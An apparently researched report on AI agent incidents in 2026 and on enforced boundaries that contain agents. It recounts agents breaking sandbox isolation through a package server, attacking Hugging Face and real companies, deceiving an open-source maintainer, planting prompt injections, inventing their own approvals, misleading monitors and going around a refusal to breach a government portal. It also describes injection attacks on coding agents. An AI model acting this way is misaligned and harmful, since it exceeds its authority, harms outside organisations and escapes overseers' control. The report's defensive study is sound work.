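In August, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate, which advises the country on cyber security, published a short notice about the case (ASD, 2026). The notice calls the behaviour specification gaming, where an agent achieves the stated objective through a shortcut its user did not intend.

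The notice does not name the assistant or describe the account it used. But if one customer's assistant could remove another customer from a list, the booking system probably failed to check who may change which record. ASD recommends that a person review an agent's actions, particularly where they may affect other users. Review would have helped only partly here, because a user who badly wants a place in the class can't be relied on to protect someone else's, so the gym's own software needed to do the check.

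### An internet connection left open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In July it ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. In ten of those runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

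In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to plant prompt injections where other AI systems might pick them up. It left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI has found no resulting harm.

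No agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. AISI ran the agents in virtual machines with open internet access so that they could download tools, and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off to measure the models' maximum capabilities. It did not tell the agents to stay away from outsiders, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also acted this way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

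One of Sol's two actions made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet, but the set-up did not work. OpenAI says AISI judged both actions unsanctioned because they involved real outside accounts and services and the task did not require them. That standard is sensible, but nobody had given it to the agent.

On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the activity had started three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring of the evaluation itself as it ran. Unlike all its other evaluations, this one also lacked fine-grained network controls. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. It says it will now require a justification for internet access each time.

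### Isolation that the agents broke

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how an agent got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes had no internet access but could reach Artifactory, an internally hosted service for installing software packages, which could itself reach the internet to fetch them. In May, during training, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving files in Artifactory for one another. Within two weeks, one of them had found a way to make Artifactory send requests to the internet on its behalf. As with the Cowork upload, an allowed service could do more than its owner intended.

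By 4 July the agents' activity had crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials by 8 July, but the same day agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board. They were working on ExploitGym, a difficult hacking test, and some looked elsewhere for its answers. One found 14 working credentials, already exposed on the public internet, for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents used these and previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. By 19 July they also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

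Difficult tasks led to much of this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the answer they needed. But they had read that the published test also checks how a solver found the answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check.

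The agents also invented their own approvals. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face and noted that its task did not cover the company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. A team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant those findings were. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an internal alert started the investigation that led to OpenAI's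 own agents.

OpenAI's technical report confirms that the company had disabled certain safeguards for the evaluation. In a test built after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the ordinary ChatGPT harness and system prompt. This result supports Liu's proposal to approve harnesses separately more strongly than the benchmark scores Liu cites, because it measures harmful behaviour.

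### A connection nobody knew about

Anthropic's test incidents fall between these two cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, whereas in Anthropic's tests a misconfiguration in an outside partner's environment had connected the models to the internet. According to Anthropic's July report, the prompts said that Claude had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the "flag", the secret it had to retrieve. Neither Anthropic nor the partner knew about the connection.

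In September Anthropic assessed four incidents, which together involved seven runs:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
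- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations, then stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic said these incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation, but it has since changed its mind. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. Its behaviour changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

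A written statement of scope might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, though this is less certain for Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that working isolation would have prevented all four incidents, whatever the models believed.

Anthropic also checked which safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The cyber classifiers that ship with Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and auto mode would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's talk of a simulation misled the monitor too. This is a good argument for hiding the agent's explanations from its reviewer, as auto mode does, and a reason for caution about OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident, which relies heavily on monitoring models' written reasoning.

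### The Medicare portal

In June an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then went to a public website with statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

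Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, saying that the information was "not sitting behind a particularly high fence" but that nobody had asked the agent to climb it.

Neither OpenAI nor the government noticed the breach when it happened. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs, but didn't email the government until 10 September. It sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), finds both the timing and the method of notification inadequate. It also finds that the government had designed its incident procedures for malicious attacks, not for an agent that exceeds its task. The review recommends that the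 government consider mandatory reporting with a deadline.

### The failures by part

| Incident | What the agent could reach | Whose access it used | What the workflow allowed | Which check was missing | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Production storage, through a token in an unrelated file | The company's, from a token made for web domains | A test task could lead directly to a production change | A narrower token; a confirmation or delay before deletion | Chose deletion as a repair |
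| Gym booking | Another customer's place on a waiting list | Not published | Changes that the user had not approved | Probably the gym's check on who may change a record | Took a shortcut to the user's goal |
| AISI | The open internet | Accounts that agents created themselves | Faulty tasks; traces that later runs could find | A network limit; live monitoring | Deceived outsiders to solve the challenge |
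| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A shared package service with an internet connection | Exposed credentials, and others taken through software flaws | Separate runs could exchange messages; testing resumed after an outage | Monitoring of the evaluation; escalation of early warnings | Broke isolation and cooperated with other agents |
| Anthropic's four incidents | The internet, by mistake | Varied; Mythos 5 used an account it registered and a victim's credentials | Runs of 10 to 34 hours with no stated scope | A test of the isolation; live blocking | Discounted signs of harm, or assumed permission |
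| Medicare portal | A public website with a flaw | Nobody's | A refusal at one site led to an attempt at another | Live monitoring; the portal's own security | Went around a refusal |

Inherited permissions were decisive only at PocketOS. In the other cases, the agents acquired most of the access that mattered by opening accounts, finding credentials or exploiting flaws. An assessment that covers only the permissions an agent starts with would miss this. The execution environment, which is not listed separately among the five parts, mattered in at least four of the six cases. A list of declared tools would not have included the stray token at PocketOS or the unintended connection in Anthropic's tests.

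### Too much capability, or a broken control?

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a containment failure, the agent gains access by defeating security controls, as in the Hugging Face incident. In an authority failure, it uses capabilities it already has to go beyond its task. Bhushan's example is the AISI case. The PocketOS incident also fits this category, because Railway accepted a valid token.

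Whether the remaining incidents were break-ins depends on whose controls we consider. Anthropic's models defeated the security of outside organisations, but they did not break out of isolation at Anthropic, because the isolation Anthropic thought it had was not there. The Medicare agent likewise got past the Australian government's controls, and nothing published suggests that it had to break OpenAI's. These incidents were break-ins for the outside organisations, but for the companies running the agents they were cases of capability exceeding authority. The gym case could be either, since it isn't clear whether the booking system had a control to break.

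The right remedy depends on which kind of failure occurred. Where agents could do more than they were authorized to do, a fairly ordinary limit was available and would probably have worked, such as a domain-only token at PocketOS or a short list of download sites at AISI. Repairing a control that agents have broken may not be enough. OpenAI removed one route out of its sandboxes, and the agents found another within days. Its new network controls are meant to stop agents from reaching the internet by compromising just one service.

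Bhushan recommends that every action carry proof of who delegated it and for what task, with authority narrowing at each step. Railway could have used such proof to refuse the deletion. It would have helped much less at AISI, because GitHub lets members of the public open accounts and has no reason to check whether a British testing institute authorised a code change. Where a service doesn't check for proof of delegation, the limit has to be on the agent's outgoing traffic.

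AISI and Anthropic also had not told their agents which external systems were outside their authority. Any reasonable person would have understood that strangers' computers were off limits, but software cannot check an action against a limit that its designers never specified.

### What incidents cannot establish

These six cases give little indication of how often agents fail. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, and Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. The two organisations counted different things under different conditions, and AISI's runs influenced one another through the accounts and messages that agents left behind.

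Four of the six incidents come from AI developers or testers who had removed at least some of the usual safeguards. These are by far the best documented, because those organisations keep transcripts and have staff to study them. The two cases from everyday use rest on a founder's account and a news report. A company deciding how to run a support agent would learn most from everyday cases like these, but the least is known about them.

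Incidents also become public only if someone chooses to publish them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, which evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public sources, of which 21 are from Anthropic's system cards and three are from an OpenAI blog post. These counts reflect which companies publish such documents, so they don't show whose agents misbehave most. METR also found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own evaluations, but included only those it considered most interesting.

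A company can fail to disclose an incident at all. In September, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed an incident in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki, and that the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. According to the technology site TNW, two outside researchers had found two months of the activity by searching the open web. A company can also miss incidents even when it searches hard for them. Anthropic's first search left out a set of transcripts that contained its fourth incident, and the company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

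None of the six incidents began with an attacker injecting instructions into the agent, but that is not evidence that such attacks are rare. A developer reviewing its own test runs will mainly find its own models' misbehaviour. A business whose agent has obeyed a planted instruction may see only an authorised call in its logs. Researchers found many of the known weaknesses, including the start-up flaws in coding agents, by looking for them before anyone reported an attack.

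An incident also doesn't prove that the missing check would have worked. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the result may be too favourable. Anthropic's replays have a similar weakness, and both companies were assessing their own products. METR and Redwood Research have published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face case, and METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents.

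Near misses would be better evidence about which controls work, but they rarely become public. AISI's report is unusual because it describes one, in which the maintainer refused the malicious code. If the token at PocketOS had covered only web domains, the agent would have received an error message, and Crane would probably never have written about it.

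## How well do enforced boundaries work in tests, and what do they cost?

Controlled tests are a better way than incidents to judge whether a limit outside the model works. An incident rarely proves that a missing limit would have worked, but in a test, researchers can give an agent the same tasks and planted instructions with and without the limit, then count how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent still completes.

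### Separate permissions for each sub-agent

CapScope, a research system from Peking University, gives each part of a coding agent only the permissions its step needs. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) explains why, using the example of a developer who asks an agent to fix failing tests. One sub-agent (the runner) runs the tests and another (the patcher) edits the source code. An attacker has planted a file that makes the tests print an official-looking note, which presents the attacker's signing key as a new key to write into the source.

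A list of forbidden actions misses this edit because it changes an ordinary source file. A policy for the whole task has to allow it, since the patcher must edit source files. CapScope can let the patcher make such edits and refuse them to the runner, which is the sub-agent that read the note. It works in four steps:

1. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call receives only the user's request and the project's file names. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
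2. Ordinary code checks the prediction, turns it into a ceiling D on permissions and freezes it.
3. When the main agent starts a sub-agent, it requests a set R of permissions for it. Code installs only {r ∈ R : r ⪯ d for some d ∈ D}, where r ⪯ d means that r allows the same kind of action as d and nothing broader.
4. Code checks every tool call against the permissions of the sub-agent that made it.

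Injected text can therefore influence what the main agent requests, but it cannot raise the ceiling.

Bouras and colleagues planted instructions to take plausible actions, such as running one of the project's own utilities. They put these instructions in five places, including a README file, a source comment and test output. They tested each place with each of five small Python repairs three times, which gave 75 runs for each arrangement.

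| Arrangement | Injected action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list made almost no difference, because it did not name the injected actions. CapScope completed as many repairs as the single task policy and four fewer than the unrestricted agent, a difference that could be due to chance. In two of its seven failures, the ceiling left out a permission that the repair needed. In two more, the runner found the right edit but the work never reached the patcher. The other three runs fixed the bug but then hit the time limit.

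The mean time overstates the usual delay because five runs reached the 15-minute limit. CapScope's median was 208 seconds. The model attempted the injected action in 34 runs, and in 27 of them it tried again after a refusal. A developer watching the screen might have stopped the model. Every run contained an attack, so the experiment doesn't show how much CapScope slows ordinary work.

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, an instruction file the agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues attribute the remaining attacks to permissions broader than a sub-agent needed, or to injected text that influenced the main agent's requests. In both cases the action was within the ceiling.

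### Checking who authorised an action

AIRGuard, another research system (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), applies the principle that an agent may use information from a document but may not treat the document as permission to act. It converts each tool call into a standard form that records the kind of action, its target, its likely effect and the source that prompted it. It then checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy covers the action, and how trustworthy the source and target are.

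For sensitive actions, AIRGuard also estimates the risk. If the estimate is high, it can ask the user, use a sandbox or block the action, but a low estimate cannot authorise an action the task does not cover. AIRGuard records earlier steps so that it can catch sequences such as reading a secret and then contacting an outside server.

Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on two benchmarks. AgentTrap has 91 attacks, hidden in places such as skills and helper scripts, and 50 harmless tasks. DTAP-150 has 100 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones, in coding, file management, finance, law and telecoms. They used a language model to judge which harmless tasks AIRGuard had clearly refused or mistaken for attacks.

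| Benchmark and model | Attack success without → with AIRGuard | Harmless tasks completed without → with | Clear false refusals with AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% | 4% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% → 9.9% | 94% → 94% | 4% |
| DTAP-150, Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% | 18% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.4-mini | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% | 6% |

Another test compared putting a policy in the prompt with enforcing it in code outside the model. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, putting AIRGuard's policy in the prompt reduced attack success only from 22% to 17%, and the agent still completed 86% of harmless tasks. Enforcing the policy in code reduced attack success to 4%, but the agent completed only 75% of harmless tasks.

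AIRGuard still depends partly on judgement. On AgentTrap, 17 attacks succeeded against it with the two GPT models, 11 of them because it did not classify the decisive action as dangerous. Qin and colleagues did not measure delay.

### What has improved since CaMeL and Progent

Much of this work follows two designs from 2025. One of them, CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, stops untrusted text from changing the agent's plan. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task. A quarantined model without tools processes the untrusted documents, so an instruction planted in them might distort a summary but cannot add a step to the program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can apply rules before each tool call.

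*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on harder work in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, giving five models 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment, divided among several agents. On these tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Most failures happened because the model had fixed its plan before seeing the data, which then required a step missing from the plan.

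The retest also exposed a security gap between agents. In one example, one agent reads job applicants' details from a database, a second summarises them and a third posts the summary on Slack. The second agent includes the summary in its instructions to the third, which trusts all of its instructions. An instruction planted in the database can therefore make the third agent email the details to an outsider, even though each agent runs CaMeL.

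The multi-CaMeL defense sends instructions and data through separate channels. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 combinations of task and attack per model. Attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On the equipment tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced completion by 3.2 points more than CaMeL in each agent did.

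Planning in advance is harder still for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could also influence which branch the agent took, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie banner.

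COBRA adds limits to each branch, such as which sites the agent may contact and what values it may send, and checks outgoing web requests and MCP calls against them. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tried 74 attacks on both COBRA and the earlier design in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. The earlier design failed against 87.8% of the attacks and COBRA against none. When there was no attack, COBRA retained 97% of task completion. COBRA's designers also wrote the benchmark used in these tests. On four benchmarks by other researchers, COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks.

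Progent, the other 2025 design, lets the agent plan as it goes. A model writes rules about which tools and arguments the task needs, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary code compares the old and new rules, applies changes that only remove permissions, and requires approval for changes that add any.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion changed little on either benchmark. The main setting approved every request for more permissions. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of changes needed approval, which would help a reviewer stay attentive. But the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that busy staff would do worse than the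 reviewer in *Progent*.

A later system, AgentCap, grants a short-lived permission for each call and checks where sensitive values came from. It accepts a payment recipient named in the user's request, but rejects one that appears only in a document the agent has read. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) compared it with Progent on the same 949 AgentDojo attacks, using GPT-4o. About 5% of attacks succeeded with either system. When there was no attack, the agent completed 78.4% of tasks with AgentCap and 68.0% with Progent, whose rules often blocked legitimate values that the model had not anticipated.

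The comparison favours AgentCap because its designers wrote its policies from the benchmark's tools and tasks, while a model generated Progent's. With GPT-5.4, AgentCap cut attack success from 33.2% to zero, but it also lowered task completion without an attack by 7.2 points. Each permission check took less than 0.2 milliseconds, so long delays like CapScope's probably come from extra model calls and repeated attempts.

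### Code or prompt text in three products

Most commercial agents work differently from these research designs. *Ring-0 by Default*, an October 2026 study by Li, Huang and colleagues, examined Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The researchers looked in coding agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating systems textbooks. They judged that 11 had a counterpart with essentially the same form and protection, and that 65 had none.

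Documentation often does not show whether code enforces a limit or the prompt only asks the model to respect it. Li and colleagues therefore ran 13 experiments on 25 of the mechanisms. In some runs they replaced the model with a script that made the tool calls, so that they could detect a missing limit even where the model would have stayed within it. The results matched their expectations for 16 mechanisms and refined their description of seven. They had classed the other two as missing, but both existed in a weak form.

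Checks often sit in individual tools rather than in the process that runs them all, so a limit can be enforced in code and still leave the same effect available by another route. Sub-agents had the same access as their parent agents to write outside the project folder in all 45 runs that tested this, and CapScope would have narrowed that access.

A missing limit can be hard to notice when the model behaves well. If a colleague edits a file while an agent is working on it, the agent may overwrite the edit, and only Claude Code's own file-writing tool checked for this. The edit still survived in all 99 valid runs with a real model, because the model reread the file or appended to it. A company that looked only at the outcome could easily conclude that the software prevented such losses.

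Li and colleagues also tested the review models in Claude Code and Codex by making them return errors or nothing. Both products blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. When the reviewers worked normally, they refused one of 45 harmless actions. The study covers particular versions running without a person present and does not measure how often attacks succeed.

### What the tests leave out

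Most of these experiments use fixed attacks. A gate in code is less sensitive to clever wording than a model is, but an attacker who studies the system can target whatever sets the gate's rules. Some attacks beat CapScope this way, by influencing which permissions the main agent requested. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave adaptive attackers to future work. Muruaga's test was stricter because it started from an already compromised model.

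None of these results shows what happens when ordinary staff write the policies. Researchers wrote the policies for AgentCap, models generated those for CapScope and Progent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any additional rules. Even experts make mistakes. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran an automatic checker on their own customer-service policy, they found that two of its rules contradicted each other, so nobody could ever delete a customer. Without such a checker, a shop manager might discover the problem only when a customer asked to have their account deleted.

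A policy may also permit a harmful action. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into checks on tool calls. In its AgentDojo tests, none of the attacks counted by the benchmark led the banking agent to take a malicious action. But injected instructions diverted payments to payees the user already knew, which the benchmark did not count. With one model, the agent also carried out deletions ordered by the attacker in nine cases. In another case, it emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned, which the written policy did not forbid. A low attack success rate can therefore leave out harm that the benchmark does not define as an attack.

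Finally, a check covers only the actions that pass through it. AIRGuard cannot stop an effect that happens inside a tool's own server. Progent does not cover an agent's built-in tools when a company installs it as a proxy between the agent and its outside tools. If CapScope allows the runner to start the test program, that program executes whatever code the project contains, so the company still needs a sandbox. COBRA does not detect desktop changes that never produce a web request.

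### When the protection is worth its cost

Benchmarks contain far more attacks than ordinary work does, which makes the costs look small beside the benefits. Let a be the share of an agent's tasks that contain an attack, Δs the fall in attack success and Δu the fall in task completion. The number of ordinary tasks lost for each attack prevented is

N = ((1 − a) ÷ a) × (Δu ÷ Δs).

Suppose that one task in 1,000 contains an attack, which is an assumption and not a measured rate.

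| Defence and test | Fall in attack success | Fall in task completion | Ordinary tasks lost per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, GPT-4o on AgentDojo | 40.5 points | 3.1 points | About 76 |
| AIRGuard, Sonnet 4.6 on AgentTrap | 30.8 points | 4 points | About 130 |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo | 33.2 points | 7.2 points | About 220 |
| AIRGuard, Haiku 4.5 on DTAP-150 | 12 points | 18 points | About 1,500 |

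When a task is lost, a person usually has to do it. If that costs the shop five dollars a ticket, the cost in the last row is 7,500 dollars per attack prevented. That is too much to spend protecting a 40-dollar refund, but it may be worthwhile for the whole customer table.

CaMeL's cost is harder to justify with a model that is more resistant to attack. No attack in the multi-agent version of AgentDojo worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so CaMeL added cost without any measured benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still succeed. A company using CaMeL with GPT-5.5 would therefore be paying for protection against attacks that aren't in the benchmark.

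Strict limits interfere least with an agent's legitimate work when the request already determines which tools, targets and values the agent needs. For a refund, for example, the order determines the card and the maximum amount. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) tests a payment gate that checks the agent's authority, a spending limit and whether the payment is a duplicate. The paper reports that the gate wrongly refused none of ten legitimate calls, and that no unauthorised payment got past it in a small adaptive test. By default, the three popular agent toolkits in the study control which tools an agent has but do not check the values in each call, so a company that uses them has to add such a gate itself.

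Enforced boundaries interfere more with legitimate work when the agent has to find out what to do as it goes. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email. Nobody can list the necessary tools before the agent reads the email, and an attacker may have written part of what it reads next. Under a strict policy, the system then has to stop the work or ask for more permissions. The same difficulty helps explain why CaMeL did worse on equipment data and computer screens than on AgentDojo's simpler tasks. AIRGuard's effect also varied with the work. It lowered task completion by 0 to 4 points on AgentTrap and by 11 to 18 points on DTAP-150.

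## How does an organisation map its boundary and keep the map accurate?

A company cannot set limits on an agent it does not know it has. Keren Katz co-leads OWASP's list of agent risks (2025); OWASP is a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers. Katz warns that companies already face attacks on agents, "often without realizing that agents are running in their environments". An engineer may have installed a coding agent on a laptop, or a supplier may have added one to software the company already used.

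### A procedure in six steps

The steps below are a synthesis, drawn mainly from OpenAI's guide and *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote in May 2026 with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

1. List every agent, including trial projects, and name a person who answers for each one.
2. Record the five parts for each agent, and the machine or service where it runs.
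3. Trace every path from text that an outsider could write to an effect that would be costly.
4. On each path, find a limit that would hold even if the model obeyed the outsider. An instruction in the prompt or a review model does not count.
5. Test the limit by attempting the forbidden action, and confirm that the affected system refused it.
6. Write down which changes require a new review.

OpenAI suggests starting with each component separately, for example by asking what a thief could do with each of the agent's tokens. ASD considers it insufficient to analyse single components, because many risks come from how they interact. Step 3 combines the two approaches, since a path usually runs through several components.

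The list in step 1 goes out of date fastest. ASD recommends regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that is not on it. Denying access gives staff a reason to register their agents, but it does not catch an agent that works through an employee's own session, because the company's systems attribute its actions to the employee.

### The parser-bug agent

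The coding agent in OpenAI's guide is a good case for trying the procedure. It has to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that interprets its input. It may read the code, run the approved tests and propose its fix as a draft pull request, but it may not put code into production. Hostile text planted in the repository instructs it to install an unapproved package and disable a security test.

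A record of the five parts might read as follows, with details added for illustration. The model entry names the version in use and any fallback model. The tools are a file editor, a shell for running tests and a connection to the code-hosting service. The agent's credential can create drafts in one repository but cannot merge them. A developer starts each task, the agent reads files that many contributors can write, and each draft triggers an automatic build. A second developer must approve the merge. The agent runs in a temporary container with no company keys.

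The hostile text can lead to harm along at least four paths:

| What the agent does | Possible effect | Independent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the package | The package's code runs with the agent's access | The company's package server supplies only approved packages |
| Disables the security test | Vulnerable code reaches production | The repository rejects changes to security tests, and the agent cannot merge |
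| Edits code that the approved tests then run | The attacker's code runs in the container | The container holds no keys and can reach only two internal services |
| Opens a draft that starts a build | The attacker's code runs with the build server's access | Builds of unreviewed drafts receive no passwords or keys |

OpenAI's example covers the first two paths. An organisation will find the other two only by following the work past the agent's own tools. The build server is easy to miss because in many companies it belongs to a different team. The package server also needs testing, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet through one.

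For step 5, a tester could plant a similar instruction in a copy of the repository. But if the model ignores it, the tester learns nothing about the limits. The tester should therefore also use the agent's credential to make the forbidden requests directly, by trying to fetch the package, merge a draft and send dummy data to an outside address. Li and colleagues replaced the model with a script in some of their experiments for the same reason.

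Testing with a planted instruction covers only some of the eight failures that OpenAI wants companies to test for. The others include an integration that changes after approval, repeated actions that disrupt a service or run up costs, and tampering with controls or logs.

OpenAI says that when a limit blocks the agent, operators should know which limit it was and what evidence would justify an exception. A developer who needs a legitimate new package can then ask the right person for it. Without that information, the developer may switch to an agent that nobody controls.

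In step 6, OpenAI proposes a review when an agent gains new tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment. The company with the parser agent should also review it when there is a change in who can start it. If the agent started working automatically on bug reports from the public, a stranger would write its first instructions, even though its model, tools and credential had not changed.

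### What the customer controls and what the provider controls

Some of the limits on the map may belong to another company. OpenAI divides responsibility according to who operates each component.

| Arrangement | Customer's responsibility | Provider's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs on the customer's systems | The runtime, its environment, credentials and access controls | The model service and the data sent to it |
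| The agent runs on the provider's platform | Who may start the agent, what it may access, what authority it has and when it needs approval | The security of the platform, the separation of its customers, and any credentials it stores |
| The work crosses both | The connectors and gateways on the customer's systems | The harness, if the provider runs it, and the model service |

Suppose a provider hosts the parser agent's harness, but the tests run through a gateway inside the company's network. The company still has to secure the gateway. OpenAI points out that such a gateway does not become the provider's responsibility just because a remote agent sends the requests. The company also sets the repository's rules and decides what the credential can do. It may not be able to inspect the harness, so it should find out beforehand what evidence the provider can supply about the harness's controls.

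An organisation can own the computer an agent runs on without controlling the agent's whole security boundary. In the Cowork upload, the agent's code ran on the customer's desktop, but the list of allowed domains and the proxy that enforced it belonged to Anthropic, which had to fix them.

OpenAI is a provider, and its division is not an agreed standard. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026; "SI" stands for "super intelligence") reports on a meeting in May of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, and lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work. For now, a customer would do well to settle in the contract who must report an incident and who can shut the agent down.

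### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its credentials as separate operations, because a stopped agent's credentials can still work and an agent can keep running after it loses a credential.

If responders stop the parser agent, the model proposes no further actions. But the draft it opened may already have started a build on another server, and that build has its own token and keeps running. If responders instead revoke the agent's repository credential, the agent can't open more drafts, but it still has the code it downloaded and can keep running commands in its container.

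Revocation may also take time to work. A service that issues temporary tokens can stop issuing them immediately, but tokens already in use remain valid until they expire or the systems that accept them cancel them. If tokens last 15 minutes, the delay is at most 15 minutes. Anthropic gives each Cowork virtual machine a session token separate from the user's own, so responders can revoke it to cut off the agent without logging the employee out.

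The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises companies to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, including by cutting its network access and its connection to the model when necessary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. An agent cut off from its model makes no new decisions, but a script it has already started will carry on. Cutting network access stops that script from sending data out, but not from deleting local files. Responders therefore also need a way to end the running processes.

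OpenAI recommends running one drill for a compromised tool and another for an attempted transfer of sensitive data before giving an agent broad autonomy. It also recommends limiting automated responses to containment actions that people have approved in advance.

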